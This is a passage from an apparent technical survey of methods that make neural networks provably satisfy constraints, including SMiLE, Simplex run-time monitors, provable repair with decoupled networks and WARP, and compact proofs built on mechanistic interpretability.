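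POLICE also allows only one region. Given two, such as the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, it gives all the corners the same signs, so the network's output is a single straight line from 0 to 3. *mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) gives each region its own pattern of active neurons, which requires changing weights as well as biases. Finding the best patterns is NP-hard, so it uses rules of thumb, and the time for each adjustment rises rapidly with the network's depth.

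In a test on a network that approximates a sine curve, with constraints on two intervals, mPOLICE reduced the constraint violation from 0.026 to 0.0008 but raised the average squared error outside those intervals from 0.0044 to 0.0072. The affine shape is exact, but the limits on the output hold only approximately because training stops once the values at the corners are within a tolerance.

The idea is better suited to controllers with few inputs. In *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) make a controller affine around the states it must avoid, and prove that the system stays out of those states if it behaves deterministically. They tested it on an inverted pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing.

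### SMiLE: rules about pairs of inputs

Neither an output layer nor POLICE can enforce a general rule about how the outputs for two different inputs should compare. In *SMiLE*, Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025) consider rules that say if two inputs differ by no more than certain amounts, their outputs may differ only within certain limits. They test monotonicity, global robustness (changing every input by at most δ changes the output by at most ε) and fairness (changing only a person's recorded race changes the output by at most ε).

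In contrast to local robustness, these rules cover every pair of possible inputs, including those that resemble no training data.

SMiLE makes the rules easier to prove because the verifier doesn't have to analyze the backbone, a large network that turns the input into a list of numbers. Two much simpler models compute a lower and an upper limit for each number, and any number outside its limits is clipped. A linear layer then produces the output from the clipped numbers. Since these always lie within the limits, a proof that covers every value within the limits also covers the real network.

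Training has three stages. The first makes the backbone and the two limiting models accurate, and keeps the lower limits below the upper ones. In the second, a solver searches for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule, and training adds a weighted penalty for the violation to the loss, as SpecRepair does. Each step changes the network to lower this total, then raises the penalty's weight if the violation remains, a procedure known as dual ascent. The third stage sets the training data aside and makes small changes to the network to remove the remaining counterexamples. It ends when the solver proves that none remain or the stage runs out of steps or time. If it runs out, the solver can still provide an upper limit on the worst violation.

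This is a certificate for a trained network, not a guarantee by construction, because different weights in the limiting models or the output layer could make the network violate the rule. But the proof doesn't use the backbone's weights, so an engineer could retrain the backbone alone and the certificate would still hold.

Francobaldi and colleagues tested robustness on a simple task, deciding whether a handwritten digit is a zero. They compared SMiLE with CROWN-IBP, the certified training method that combines intervals with linear bounds. For each radius δ, the table gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, on 1,000 test images. The SMiLE figures are averages over three values of ε.

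| δ | CROWN-IBP | SMiLE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100.0% / 99.9% | 98.8% / 97.6% |
| 0.025 | 99.8% / 99.6% | 98.6% / 96.4% |
| 0.050 | 99.7% / 99.2% | 97.9% / 94.3% |
| 0.075 | 99.6% / 99.2% | 97.1% / 92.4% |
| 0.100 | 99.6% / 99.0% | 95.9% / 90.6% |

CROWN-IBP did better at every radius. SMiLE's result at the largest radius is also weaker than it looks. Only about a tenth of the digits are zeros, so a network that always outputs "not zero" would have a certified accuracy of about 90%.

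SMiLE's advantage is speed. Training took 7,717 seconds on average, compared with 14,138 for CROWN-IBP. Classifying and certifying the test images took 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.2, because SMiLE needs no new proof for each image. It answers "zero" if its output is positive. No allowed change to an image can move the output by more than ε, so the answer is certain to be robust whenever the output is above ε or below −ε.

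The method of proof limits how much the backbone can contribute. The solver treats the clipped values for the two inputs as independent, even when the inputs are identical. A network therefore passes the robustness test only if, for any single input, the limits confine the output to a range no wider than ε. If the output is above ε, this whole range is positive, so the limiting models determine the answer. In the digit experiment those models were linear, so every certified answer was essentially that of a linear classifier. For monotonicity, the range must be a single point, so the backbone has no influence.

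SMiLE did better on fairness, where it was more accurate than CertiFair on three datasets about reoffending, law school admission and crime rates. CertiFair is designed for fairness but gives no guarantee for individual inputs. All the SMiLE networks in these experiments were proved to have no remaining violations.

### Corrections at run time

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024) point out in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* that methods with guarantees either handle only some kinds of constraint or rely on an external component at runtime. Such a component can leave most of the network's behaviour unchanged.

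Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, add gates only where verification fails. They run a verifier on the property's input set, and if it finds no proof, they split the set in half and try again on each part. When they cannot divide a part any further, they make a copy of the network for it and fix the outputs of the copy's neurons that contribute most to the violation, until the verifier can prove the property there. At run time, a gate sends each input in one of these parts to the matching copy, and all other inputs go to the original network.

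The repair succeeded in 98.5% of cases on ACAS Xu, 94.8% on MNIST and 96.7% on CIFAR-10, and the repaired networks gave the same answer as the originals on 97.5% of inputs. Dong and colleagues accept any output that the property allows, even if it differs from the original network's answer. The output can also change abruptly where the network switches from one copy to another.

A self-correcting classifier has a final layer that checks the class scores. If the scores break a rule about the order of the classes, the layer rearranges them into an order that the rule allows. Since it does this for any scores, the output follows the rule whatever the network's weights are.

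In the Simplex architecture, a neural network normally controls the system, and a monitor can hand control completely to a simple backup controller that has a proof of safety. The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The backup needs 40 metres to stop the car, but the network might accelerate until the next check. If the car can accelerate at no more than 2 metres per second squared, it could travel 2.01 metres in that time, reach 20.2 metres per second, and then need another 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the backup when an obstacle is less than about 42.8 metres away.

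This proof makes no assumptions about the network, so it holds even for networks far too large to verify. But it depends on a correct model of the car and its brakes. Min and Azizan discuss a similar technique, shielding, which replaces a learned controller's unsafe decisions with those of a backup. They object that shielding separates learning from enforcement and often reduces performance, because the network usually cannot learn from the corrections. If the network often comes close to the limit, the backup does much of the driving.

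### When an allowed output is still wrong

The ACAS Xu rule φ₂ is a hard case for all these corrections, although a final layer can enforce it easily. Whenever the network gives "clear of conflict" the highest score for a distant, slow intruder, the layer lowers that score to match the highest score among the four turns. All 45 networks would then satisfy φ₂, whatever their weights.

But the system advises the action with the lowest score. Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 3 and the turns score 1, 2, 2 and 2.5. The layer lowers the 3 to 2.5, and the system still advises the turn that scores 1. This layer can change the advice only when all four turns have exactly the same score. The networks would pass verification and still advise needless turns. A layer that rearranges the scores can have the same result, for example by swapping the 3 with the 2.5.

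The layer also hides errors. Without it, a verifier would have returned encounters in which the network ranks "clear of conflict" as the worst option, and an engineer could have investigated why. Projection hides errors similarly. In the example with y₁ ≥ x × y₂ at x = 1, it turns both (3, 5) and (2, 6) into (4, 4). The training loss is the same for both, so training does not favor the output with the smaller violation. Recording the size of each correction would preserve this information, and frequent large corrections would suggest that the network has not learned the task.

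The rule itself may also be wrong. In SMiLE's monotonicity tests, most of the target functions decrease in places, so no monotone network could match them. Francobaldi and colleagues did this deliberately, but an engineer could do it by mistake. In counterexample-guided training, such a conflict may show up as an unusually large number of rounds, as with Muraro's second rule. A network that is monotone by construction has no counterexamples, so the only sign of the conflict is a larger error on the data. The theorem that HardNet can approximate any target applies only if the target satisfies the constraints.

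These problems matter less when every allowed output is acceptable. In the vehicle experiment, any controls that satisfy both inequalities keep the vehicle away from the obstacles, so a badly trained network may waste energy but won't cause a collision. φ₂ is much weaker, because it allows most of the bad advice a network could give. A stricter rule could require "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score for every distant, slow intruder. A final layer could enforce that too, but then the network would have no influence on the advice in those encounters.

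## Repairing a trained network with a proof

Provable repair starts from a network that already works most of the time and changes its weights so that it provably meets a specification. The engineer usually wants to keep nearly everything else the network has learned, so most methods look for the smallest change that meets the specification.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, set four aims for a repair:

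- The repaired network gives correct outputs on the faulty inputs in the repair set.
- It also gives correct outputs on similar inputs outside the set.
- It behaves as before on dissimilar inputs.
- Computing the repair is fast.

Drawdown is the loss of behaviour that was correct before the repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur measure it as the percentage-point drop in accuracy on inputs unlike the repaired ones.

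Engineers often fine-tune the network instead, running more gradient descent on a small set of inputs it gets wrong. Fine-tuning guarantees none of the four aims. It may stop while the network still gets some of those inputs wrong, nothing limits how much the outputs for other inputs change, and the result and running time depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate. When it fails, the engineer cannot tell whether no repair exists or whether other settings would have found one. Retraining on those inputs together with all the original data takes days or weeks for a large network, and the original data may be private or lost.

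### The smallest change as a verification problem

A verifier normally holds the weights constant and searches over inputs. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) instead holds the faulty input constant and searches over changes to one layer's weights. The earlier layers then produce constant values, so the rest of the calculation is a ReLU network whose inputs are the weight changes. The verifier determines whether any changes of size at most δ correct the output, and a binary search over δ finds the smallest. Each additional faulty input adds another copy of the network to the query, so the problem quickly becomes too hard to solve.

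The last layer is easier to repair because no ReLU follows it. If we measure a repair by its largest single weight change, finding the smallest repair of this layer is a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear inequalities. Standard solvers handle large linear programs well.

In a small example from Goldberger and colleagues, two hidden neurons h₁ and h₂ give class 1 the score h₁ − h₂ and class 2 the score −h₁ + h₂. For one input, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 2, so the scores are −2 and 2 and the network picks class 2, but the correct answer is class 1. The provably smallest repair to the weights changes both weights on h₂ by 1, which sets them to zero and makes the scores equal. This ruins the classifier, because the scores are now h₁ and −h₁ for every input, and h₁ is never negative, so class 2 can never score higher than class 1.

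Repair can also lower the accuracy of larger networks. Goldberger and colleagues took an MNIST network with 97% accuracy and, separately for each of 100 images, computed the smallest change to its last layer that altered its classification of that image. When they measured size by the largest single weight change, accuracy fell to 87% on average. When they measured it by the sum of all the changes, accuracy averaged 94% but fell to 56% in the worst case.

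They also ran the counterexample-guided loop on an ACAS Xu network, making a minimal change in each round. They stopped the run after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third modification.

### The two roles of a ReLU weight

Sotoudeh and Thakur explain why repairing a layer before the last one is so hard. For x between 0 and 2, their example network computes

net(x) = −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

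Up to x = 1, the second neuron is off and the output is −x. Above that, both neurons are on and the output is −x + (x − 1) = −1.

Suppose the weight on x in the second neuron rises from 1 to 2, so the neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1). Where both neurons are on, the output is now x − 1 instead of −1. The neuron also turns on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. Changing the weight therefore changes both the linear function and the region where it applies.

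As a result, the effect of the weight changes abruptly. At x = 0.75, raising the weight from 1 doesn't change the output until the weight reaches 4/3, where the neuron turns on. After that, the output rises by 0.75 for each unit of weight. In a deep network, changing one weight can switch many neurons on or off, and a solver may have to consider a huge number of on/off combinations. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that repairing even a single layer is NP-hard.

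### Decoupled networks

Their solution is a decoupled network, which has two copies of the weights. One copy, the activation channel, determines which neurons are on. The other, the value channel, computes the output. For a ReLU network, it works as follows:

1. The activation channel processes the input in the ordinary way and records which neurons are on.
2. The value channel processes the same input with those recorded states. If a neuron is on in the activation channel, its counterpart passes its value along unchanged, even if that value is negative. If the neuron is off, its counterpart returns 0.
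3. The result of the value channel is the network's output.

Both copies start with the original weights, so the decoupled network initially gives the same outputs as the original. The repair changes only the value channel, which leaves every on/off state unchanged. For any input, the output is therefore a linear function of the weights in any one layer of the value channel.

In the example, the outputs at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 are −0.5 and −1. The repair has to move them into the intervals [−1, −0.8] and [−0.2, 0]. Let a be the change to the first neuron's weight, b the change to the second neuron's weight, and c the change to the second neuron's bias. The new outputs are

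output at 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5a
output at 1.5 = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The second neuron is off at x = 0.5, so only a affects the output there, and a must be at least 0.6. Setting a to 0.6 lowers the output at x = 1.5 to −1.9, so 1.5b + c must be at least 1.7. Each unit of b adds 1.5 to that output and each unit of c adds 1, so the smallest total change uses b alone, with b = 1.7/1.5, or about 1.13. The repaired outputs are exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

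These weights would not work in an ordinary network. The second neuron would compute max(0, 2.13x − 1), which is already positive at x = 0.5, so the output there would be about −0.73 instead of −0.8. The decoupled network keeps the neuron off until x = 1, where the neuron's value jumps from 0 to 1.13 and the output jumps from −1.6 to −0.47. An ordinary ReLU network is continuous, so repairing a hidden layer can introduce jumps that the original network did not have.

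For a real network, the linear program has one variable for each weight in the chosen layer and a few inequalities for each faulty input. In polynomial time, the solver either finds the smallest change to that layer of the decoupled network that fixes the outputs for those inputs or proves that no such change exists. The method also works with smooth activation functions such as tanh, because the value channel can use the tangent line at the point the activation channel computes.

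### From single inputs to regions

Suppose the output must instead stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Changes to the value channel don't move the boundary at x = 1, so the repaired network is still linear from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5. A straight line stays between two limits if both of its ends do, so constraining the output at four key points is enough: x = 0.5, x = 1.5, and x = 1 approached from each side, since the output may jump there. The original output at x = 1 is −1, which is too low. The smallest repair reduces the first neuron's weight from 1 to 0.8, and the outputs at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 become −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7.

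With more inputs, each linear piece is a flat-sided shape and the key points are its corners. This reduction works for any ReLU network in principle, but the number of pieces grows quickly. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical results suggesting roughly mⁿ pieces for m neurons and a region with n dimensions. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 90,000 pieces on a plane and 2.4 trillion over all five inputs. Their software could find the pieces along a line through a large network's input space, or on a plane for a medium-sized network. They therefore repaired networks on lines and flat slices of the input space.

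### Drawdown in three experiments

A nine-class version of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, correctly identified 93.6% of ordinary photographs but only 18.6% of 752 photographs that often fool modern classifiers. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it on sets of 100 to 752 of these difficult photographs. Provable repair and fine-tuning both made the network classify every photograph in the set correctly, but they differed in drawdown, which the table gives in percentage points.

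| Photographs in the repair set | Provable repair | Fine-tuning, batches of 2 | Fine-tuning, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 15.4 | 13.4 |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards provable repair, because Sotoudeh and Thakur tried repairing ten layers and report the one with the lowest drawdown on the same test photographs. Repairs to early layers could do much more damage. With all 752 photographs, repairing the best layer took eight and a half minutes, compared with 82 and 153 minutes for fine-tuning, but trying all ten layers in turn took over four hours. The solver also proved that two of the ten layers could not be repaired, whereas fine-tuning never proves that a repair is impossible.

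In another experiment, a network that recognises handwritten digits was 96.5% accurate on clear images and about 20% accurate on images with artificial fog. Each region was a line from a clear image to its foggy version, with every amount of fog in between. The table shows the results for 100 lines, which had 16,024 key points in total. Generalisation is the gain in accuracy on 10,000 foggy test images, in percentage points.

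| Method | Drawdown | Generalisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable repair, middle layer | 2.4 | 42.9 | 10 min 56 s |
| Provable repair, last layer | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 2 s |

With the better learning rate, fine-tuning generalised better than either provable repair and did about as little damage, but it gave no proof for the lines. Fine-tuning also requires choosing a learning rate, which provable repair does not, and its results were unpredictable. With 50 lines, the higher learning rate left the network no better than chance.

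For ACAS Xu, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a network that violates φ₈, a rule that allows either of two actions. Such a rule is not a linear constraint, so at each key point they required whichever of the two actions the original network preferred. A proof at the corners of a piece covers the whole piece only if the same action is required at all of its corners. Otherwise a forbidden action could win somewhere between two corners. They repaired the network on ten random flat slices through the five-dimensional input set. Only the last layer could be repaired, and this took 21 seconds.

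The repaired network still got right all 5,466 test points that the original had got right. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 known counterexamples outside the ten slices. It still violates φ₈ on the other 290, which is possible because the proof covers only the slices. Fine-tuning broke 650 of the points that had been right and still had not finished after 78 minutes. A gentler version adjusted a single layer and stopped early. When applied to either of the last two layers, it corrected all the known counterexamples outside the slices and broke fewer than 1% of the points that had been right, but it left errors on the slices.

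### Keeping the original architecture

A decoupled network needs special software and up to twice the computation, so later researchers looked for repairs that only change the weights of the original network. One way is to add constraints that keep neurons in their current states at the repair points. In the example with a, b and c, the second neuron must stay off at x = 0.5, which requires 0.5b + c to be at most 0.5. The smallest solution is then a = 0.6, b = 1.2 and c = −0.1. The total change rises from 1.73 to 1.9, but the result is an ordinary, continuous ReLU network with outputs of −0.8 and −0.2.

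Tao and colleagues (2023) developed APRNN, a repair method that preserves the network's architecture. According to *REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), it also solves a linear program.

Changing only the last layer preserves the architecture too. This works even for transformers, despite their complicated attention layers, because everything before the last layer turns each repair image into a fixed list of numbers. Nawas and colleagues (2024) used this approach in PRoViT, a repair method for vision transformers, which classify images. Ishimoto and colleagues describe three versions. The first solves a linear program for the last layer, and the second fine-tunes that layer until every repair image is classified correctly. The third makes one fine-tuning pass through the repair images, then uses the linear program to correct those still misclassified.

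Ishimoto and colleagues' method changes weights deeper inside a vision transformer, but it provides no proof. It selects suspicious weights and searches for better values, much as Sohn and colleagues did for older image networks. Its average repair rate over 18 sets of errors was 74.7%, compared with 17.1% for Sohn's method.

### Repairing unfair decisions

Individual fairness requires a network to give the same answer to any two people who differ only in protected attributes, such as gender, race or age. The property's input set contains all the variants of one person. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, repair a network for 100 such sets at once, in two stages:

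1. Gradient descent adjusts all the layers before the last one to tighten the bounds on their output over each set, while an ordinary loss on some training data preserves accuracy. This resembles certified training.
2. A solver finds the smallest change to the last layer that makes every answer within a set the same.

The solver has to choose between "yes to all" and "no to all" for each set. This adds a variable that can only be 0 or 1, which turns the linear program into a mixed-integer program. Mixed-integer programs are much harder to solve in the worst case, but the whole repair took 18 seconds on average.

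How much the last layer must change depends on how tight the bounds are. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the hidden neurons are h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂), and the network approves a person if 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂ is at least zero. The protected attribute x₁ ranges from 0 to 8, and x₂ ranges from −1 to 1. The score is 0.2 at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, but −0.6 at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1, so the network is unfair. Interval bounds allow h₁ and h₂ to reach 14 at the same time, although no input makes both that large. Guarding against this case requires a total weight change of 0.129. Linear bounds reduce this to 0.098, and with exact bounds 0.075 would be enough.

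Ma and colleagues use linear bounds. With these bounds, both the new weights and the neuron values are unknown, and a linear program cannot contain their product. They therefore remove the neuron values by duality, a standard technique that replaces the lowest score over all possible neuron values with an equal maximum over new variables, which never multiply the weights.

They tested the method on networks that predict income, credit risk, reoffending and whether a bank's customer will open a deposit account. Every repaired network was provably fair on all 100 sets. On the full datasets, the average share of people with an unfair variant fell from 10.56% to 0.43%, while the best earlier method reduced it to 3.02%. On random inputs, the share fell from 4.79% to 0.33%. These reductions were measured rather than proved, because the proof covers only the 100 sets. Accuracy fell by 2.27 points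 on average.

A network can also satisfy this property by giving everyone the same answer. On the credit data, the repaired networks showed no unfairness in any test and had an accuracy of 69.67%. About 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good risks, so a network that approved everyone would be about as accurate. There is less reason to suspect this on the other datasets, because most of the repaired networks still treated some cases unfairly.

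### WARP: repairing a hidden layer of a language model

BERT and DistilBERT are small transformers that can classify text. With two classes, each model's last layer has only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, argue that this is too few to correct the model's answers on many texts without damaging its other answers. They instead repair the layer just before it, which has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights.

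That layer is followed by a ReLU or tanh, so its weights do not affect the scores linearly. WARP approximates the effect with gradients. For each text, the gap is again the score of the desired class minus the highest other score. If β is the list of changes and g the gradient of the gap with respect to β, the new gap is approximately gap + g·β. WARP then solves

minimise (ρ/2) × ‖β‖² + λ × (sum of all ξ)

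subject to

- gap + g·β + ξ ≥ 1.0 for each text to repair
- gap + g·β ≥ 0.3 for each text to protect

Each text to repair has its own nonnegative ξ, which measures how far that text falls short of its target. The constants ρ and λ set how heavily the objective penalizes large changes and shortfalls. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so this is a quadratic program, and solvers can find its exact minimum efficiently.

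Solving once is rarely enough, because the approximation holds only for small changes. For example, the slope of tanh at 0 is 1, so the approximation predicts that the output rises by 1 when the input goes from 0 to 1, but it really rises by 0.76. WARP therefore recalculates the gradients at the new weights and solves again, until the real gap is at least 1.0 for every text to repair. This took four to six rounds. Before the first round, WARP also fine-tunes the layer being repaired and the last layer on eight extra texts, to find weights at which changes to the layer being repaired strongly affect the answer.

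Hsu and colleagues tested WARP on judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). The aim was to correct the model on 47 to 108 altered texts that had fooled it, while preserving its answers on 200 or 800 texts that it classified correctly. They compared WARP with fine-tuning the whole model and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a restricted change, here to the same layer that WARP changes.

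WARP and full fine-tuning corrected all the texts in the repair set, while LoRA corrected between 45.5% and 91.9%. Each pair of numbers in the table gives accuracy on ordinary texts, then on new altered texts.

| Task and model | Original | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | WARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 98.2% / 22.3% | 97.5% / 56.7% | 93.6% / 50.2% | 91.4% / 69.0% |
| SST-2, BERT | 98.5% / 23.2% | 98.0% / 60.0% | 93.8% / 56.7% | 92.7% / 64.7% |
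| RTE, DistilBERT | 99.2% / 37.4% | 97.0% / 32.3% | 80.8% / 36.3% | 83.8% / 44.1% |
| RTE, BERT | 99.0% / 39.3% | 99.0% / 40.6% | 87.4% / 40.1% | 86.2% / 47.9% |

WARP generalised best to new altered texts in all four cases, although its RTE results are below the 50% that guessing would give. Its drawdown is also large. The model classified all the ordinary texts correctly just before the repair, but misclassified between 7.3% and 16.2% of them afterwards.

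It isn't clear that using a hidden layer explains the success. To keep the program small, WARP allows changes along only two directions in each round, so β has 2 × 768 = 1,536 entries, which is no more than the number of weights in the last layer. (Hsu and colleagues state 3,072, which is the number of parameters in LoRA.) They did not test a last-layer repair for comparison.

The protected texts matter more than the search for a small change. Without them, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to about 1%. The smallest change apparently came close to reversing every answer, which corrects all the errors in the repair set when a task has only two classes. Protecting 2,400 reviews instead of 800 raised DistilBERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 91.4% to 95.8%, but lowered its accuracy on new altered reviews from 69.0% to 64.3%.

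WARP's guarantees are weaker than those of the linear program for decoupled networks. Its loop ends successfully only when every text to be repaired passes, so success guarantees those repairs. However, the loop isn't guaranteed to succeed, and no result shows that the final change is the smallest possible. Running any classifier on a finite list of texts proves just as much about those texts, so full fine-tuning's perfect score on the repair set is equally certain. For protected texts, the constraint applies only to the approximate gap, so Hsu and colleagues checked the real gap afterwards. On SST-2, 16 of the 1,600 protected texts across the two models missed the margin of 0.3, though the models still classified them correctly.

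WARP also certifies a radius around each repaired text, using the gap and a Lipschitz constant. The certificate covers changes up to this radius in the list of numbers that enters the repaired layer, but replacing a single word can change those numbers by much more. For DistilBERT on SST-2, only 5 of the 1,207 new altered texts came within 20 times the certified radius of the nearest repaired text.

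## Proofs built on an understanding of the network

Certified training and provable repair search over the weights without requiring anyone to know how the network reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network's weights into an algorithm that a person can follow. A proof may then only have to check that the weights carry out this algorithm, which can take far fewer steps than checking every input.

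Suppose a network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them can prove that it is always correct, but the proof is long, and a fifth number would make it at least 64 times longer. If the network works by finding the largest number and then copying it to the output, it is enough to prove that the first step always finds the largest number and that the second copies every number correctly. Both facts concern single numbers or pairs of numbers, so a few thousand checks might establish them.

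### The largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers on this task, each from a different random start. Each transformer has one attention layer and no other hidden layers. On average they answer 99.92% of all inputs correctly. The aim was to prove a lower limit on this share, so the theorem allows exceptions, unlike the properties in earlier sections.

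Gross and colleagues first worked out the network's algorithm. The attention layer takes a weighted average of the four numbers' vectors, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. A number that is 10 below the largest gets about 1/230,000 of the largest number's weight. The rest of the layer copies the number that dominates the average to the output, and the order of the numbers has little effect.

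They then wrote 102 proof procedures, each of which takes a transformer's weights and computes a lower bound on its accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the procedure performs.

The procedure called cubic lets a proof skip most inputs. For the input 5, 20, 40, 12, the correct answer is 40. For any wrong answer, each number in the input contributes a separate term to a total, and the transformer ranks 40 above that answer as long as the total is negative. Leaving order aside, the total for this input is the average of the totals for 5, 5, 40, 12 and 20, 20, 40, 12. If the transformer ranks 40 higher on both of those, it also does so on the original input. The proof therefore only has to consider inputs with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst order for each.

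Shorter proofs use more of the algorithm. Because numbers far below the largest get almost no weight, a proof can assume they have the worst possible effect without checking which numbers they are. The table gives averages over the 151 transformers.

| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
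| Cubic | The separate paths through the layer | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | Also, small numbers get little weight | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | Also, one pattern describes the attention weights | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention | The same, with a cheaper limit on the leftover error | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

Unexplained dimensions are the numbers still needed to describe the transformer's behaviour fully, given the proof's assumptions about its structure. Brute force makes no such assumptions, so it needs a score for each of 64 answers on each of 16.8 million inputs, which is 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs three tables of 64 × 64 numbers and two small ones for position.

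Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter, which Gross and colleagues take as evidence that short proofs require understanding. Part of this relation is probably unavoidable, because a procedure that reads fewer numbers also does less arithmetic. Another of their comparisons avoids this problem by using several procedures that replace the table of attention weights with its single strongest pattern. For proofs of the same type, the proven accuracy was higher on transformers in which that pattern was more dominant, so a more accurate explanation gave a better bound without a longer proof. In the clearest case, the pattern's dominance explained 41% of the variation in proven accuracy.

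The table also shows that little of the saving depends on the learned algorithm. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. It relies mainly on the architecture, which an engineer knows before training starts. Using the algorithm as well makes the proof another 16 times shorter but loses 25 points.

### Why small errors ruin short proofs

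Some of the lost accuracy comes from minimising the terms of a sum separately, the same shortcut that makes interval bounds loose. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by moving the predictable part of one term into the other before minimising. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy.

That remedy relies on knowing how the two parts depend on each other. The harder obstacle is "compounding structureless error". The table of attention weights is a product of four matrices. Its strongest pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the table with that pattern causes only a small error. But computing the whole table takes time, and a shorter proof would simplify each of the four matrices separately. The proof must then allow for the worst possible combination of the four leftover errors. This worst-case bound is orders of magnitude larger than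 the real error, so the proof guarantees almost nothing.

The gap between the worst-case error and the typical error can grow quickly with depth. If a neuron adds up 100 errors of size 0.01 with random signs, the total is typically about 0.1, but in the worst case it is 1. If a neuron in the next layer adds up 100 such totals in the same way, the typical error is about 1 and the worst case is 100. The ratio of the worst case to the typical error grows tenfold with each layer, so after five layers it is 100,000.

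A proof has to assume the worst case unless it includes a reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short reason exists. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, but the resulting method would not be sound.

### Symmetry and integrals

Symmetry can shorten a proof much more. Suppose a network adds hours a and b on a clock, and its score for each answer c depends only on c − a − b. If it gets 0 + 0 right, it gets every sum right, so a single run proves all of them.

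Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a similar symmetry in 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements and therefore 14,400 pairs. The symmetry in a trained network is only approximate, so the proof has three steps:

1. Build an idealised network in which the symmetry is exact, and use one run to find the margin by which the correct answer wins.
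2. Compute an upper limit on how far the real network's scores differ from the idealised ones.
3. Count a pair as proved if the margin exceeds this limit.

The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. All 100 networks were always correct, but the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45 of them and guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues then inspected the networks and found that 45 did not work the way the researchers' explanation described. For the other 55, the proof guaranteed 91.7% accuracy on average.

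A proof based on an earlier explanation of such networks guaranteed 0% every time. Earlier experiments that altered the networks' internal values had not exposed this gap. Compact proofs are therefore a demanding test of an explanation, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. A failed proof is weaker evidence, because a correct explanation may have been translated into bounds that are too loose.

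Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. They showed that the 512 hidden neurons approximate an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles. In their main example, the proven upper limit on the relative error was between 48% and 70%, while the true error was between 3% and 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

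In each of these main experiments, exhaustive testing was feasible and gave the exact answer. The results show that an explanation can shorten a proof, but the short proofs established nothing that exhaustive testing had not. People also wrote the proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. The paper proposes starting from a crosscoder, a second model that describes the values in several layers with one shared set of features, but leaves a formal proof of this kind to future work.

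### BlockCert and copied blocks

Andric (2025) applies *BlockCert* to much larger models, including TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. A transformer is a stack of blocks. BlockCert writes a replacement for each block in an explicit format, runs the original and the replacement on a set of prompts, and records the differences in a certificate that anyone can recompute.

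A theorem then bounds the combined error of the blocks. Suppose the first replacement is off by at most 0.01, and the second is off by at most 0.02 and stretches distances by at most a factor of 3. Then the combined error is at most 3 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05. Andric proved the general version in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

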